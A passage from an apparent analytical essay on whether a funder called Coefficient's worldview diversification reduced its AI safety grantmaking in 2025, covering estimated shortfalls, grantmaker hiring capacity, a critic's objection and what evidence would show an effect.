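| She uses those proportions but spends 10% of $21 billion in assets | $1.77 billion |

The third row suggests that diversification cost AI safety $324 million in 2025. Coefficient has told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Granting the extra money would take about 11 new grantmakers at the lower figure, or three or four at the higher one. Coefficient said that when it hires one person fewer, the money that person would have granted usually stays unspent for another year.

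A critic answered that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient replied that some groups with funding gaps fall below its bar for extra money, while others are waiting for staff to review them. Even if all five deserved the money, they would absorb only $50 million of the $324 million. A longtermist might also save the rest for better opportunities later, and so spend less in 2025 without caring less about the future.

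### What would count as an effect

The best evidence that diversification reduced total AI funding would be a record of the AI team rejecting a grant because its share had run out, while grants that were weaker by longtermist standards went ahead elsewhere. It would also be evidence if AI's share changed soon after Coefficient published a change in its confidence in longtermism, provided that assets, staff and AI capabilities had stayed about the same. Berger reported in 2021 that the longtermist budget had unspent money, which is evidence against the idea that the budget's size was limiting grants at the time.

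If an AI stream with its own near-termist standard funded projects that the catastrophic risk team had rejected because of its value assumptions, that would be evidence that hedging changed the mix of AI projects funded. It would count against such an effect if funders without a stream like this chose the same projects.

AI and biosecurity's combined share of Coefficient's giving looks almost the same for 2025 and 2026, but that is not good evidence of a fixed allocation. Coefficient did not announce a percentage beforehand, and the share would have risen sharply without the July increase for GiveWell.
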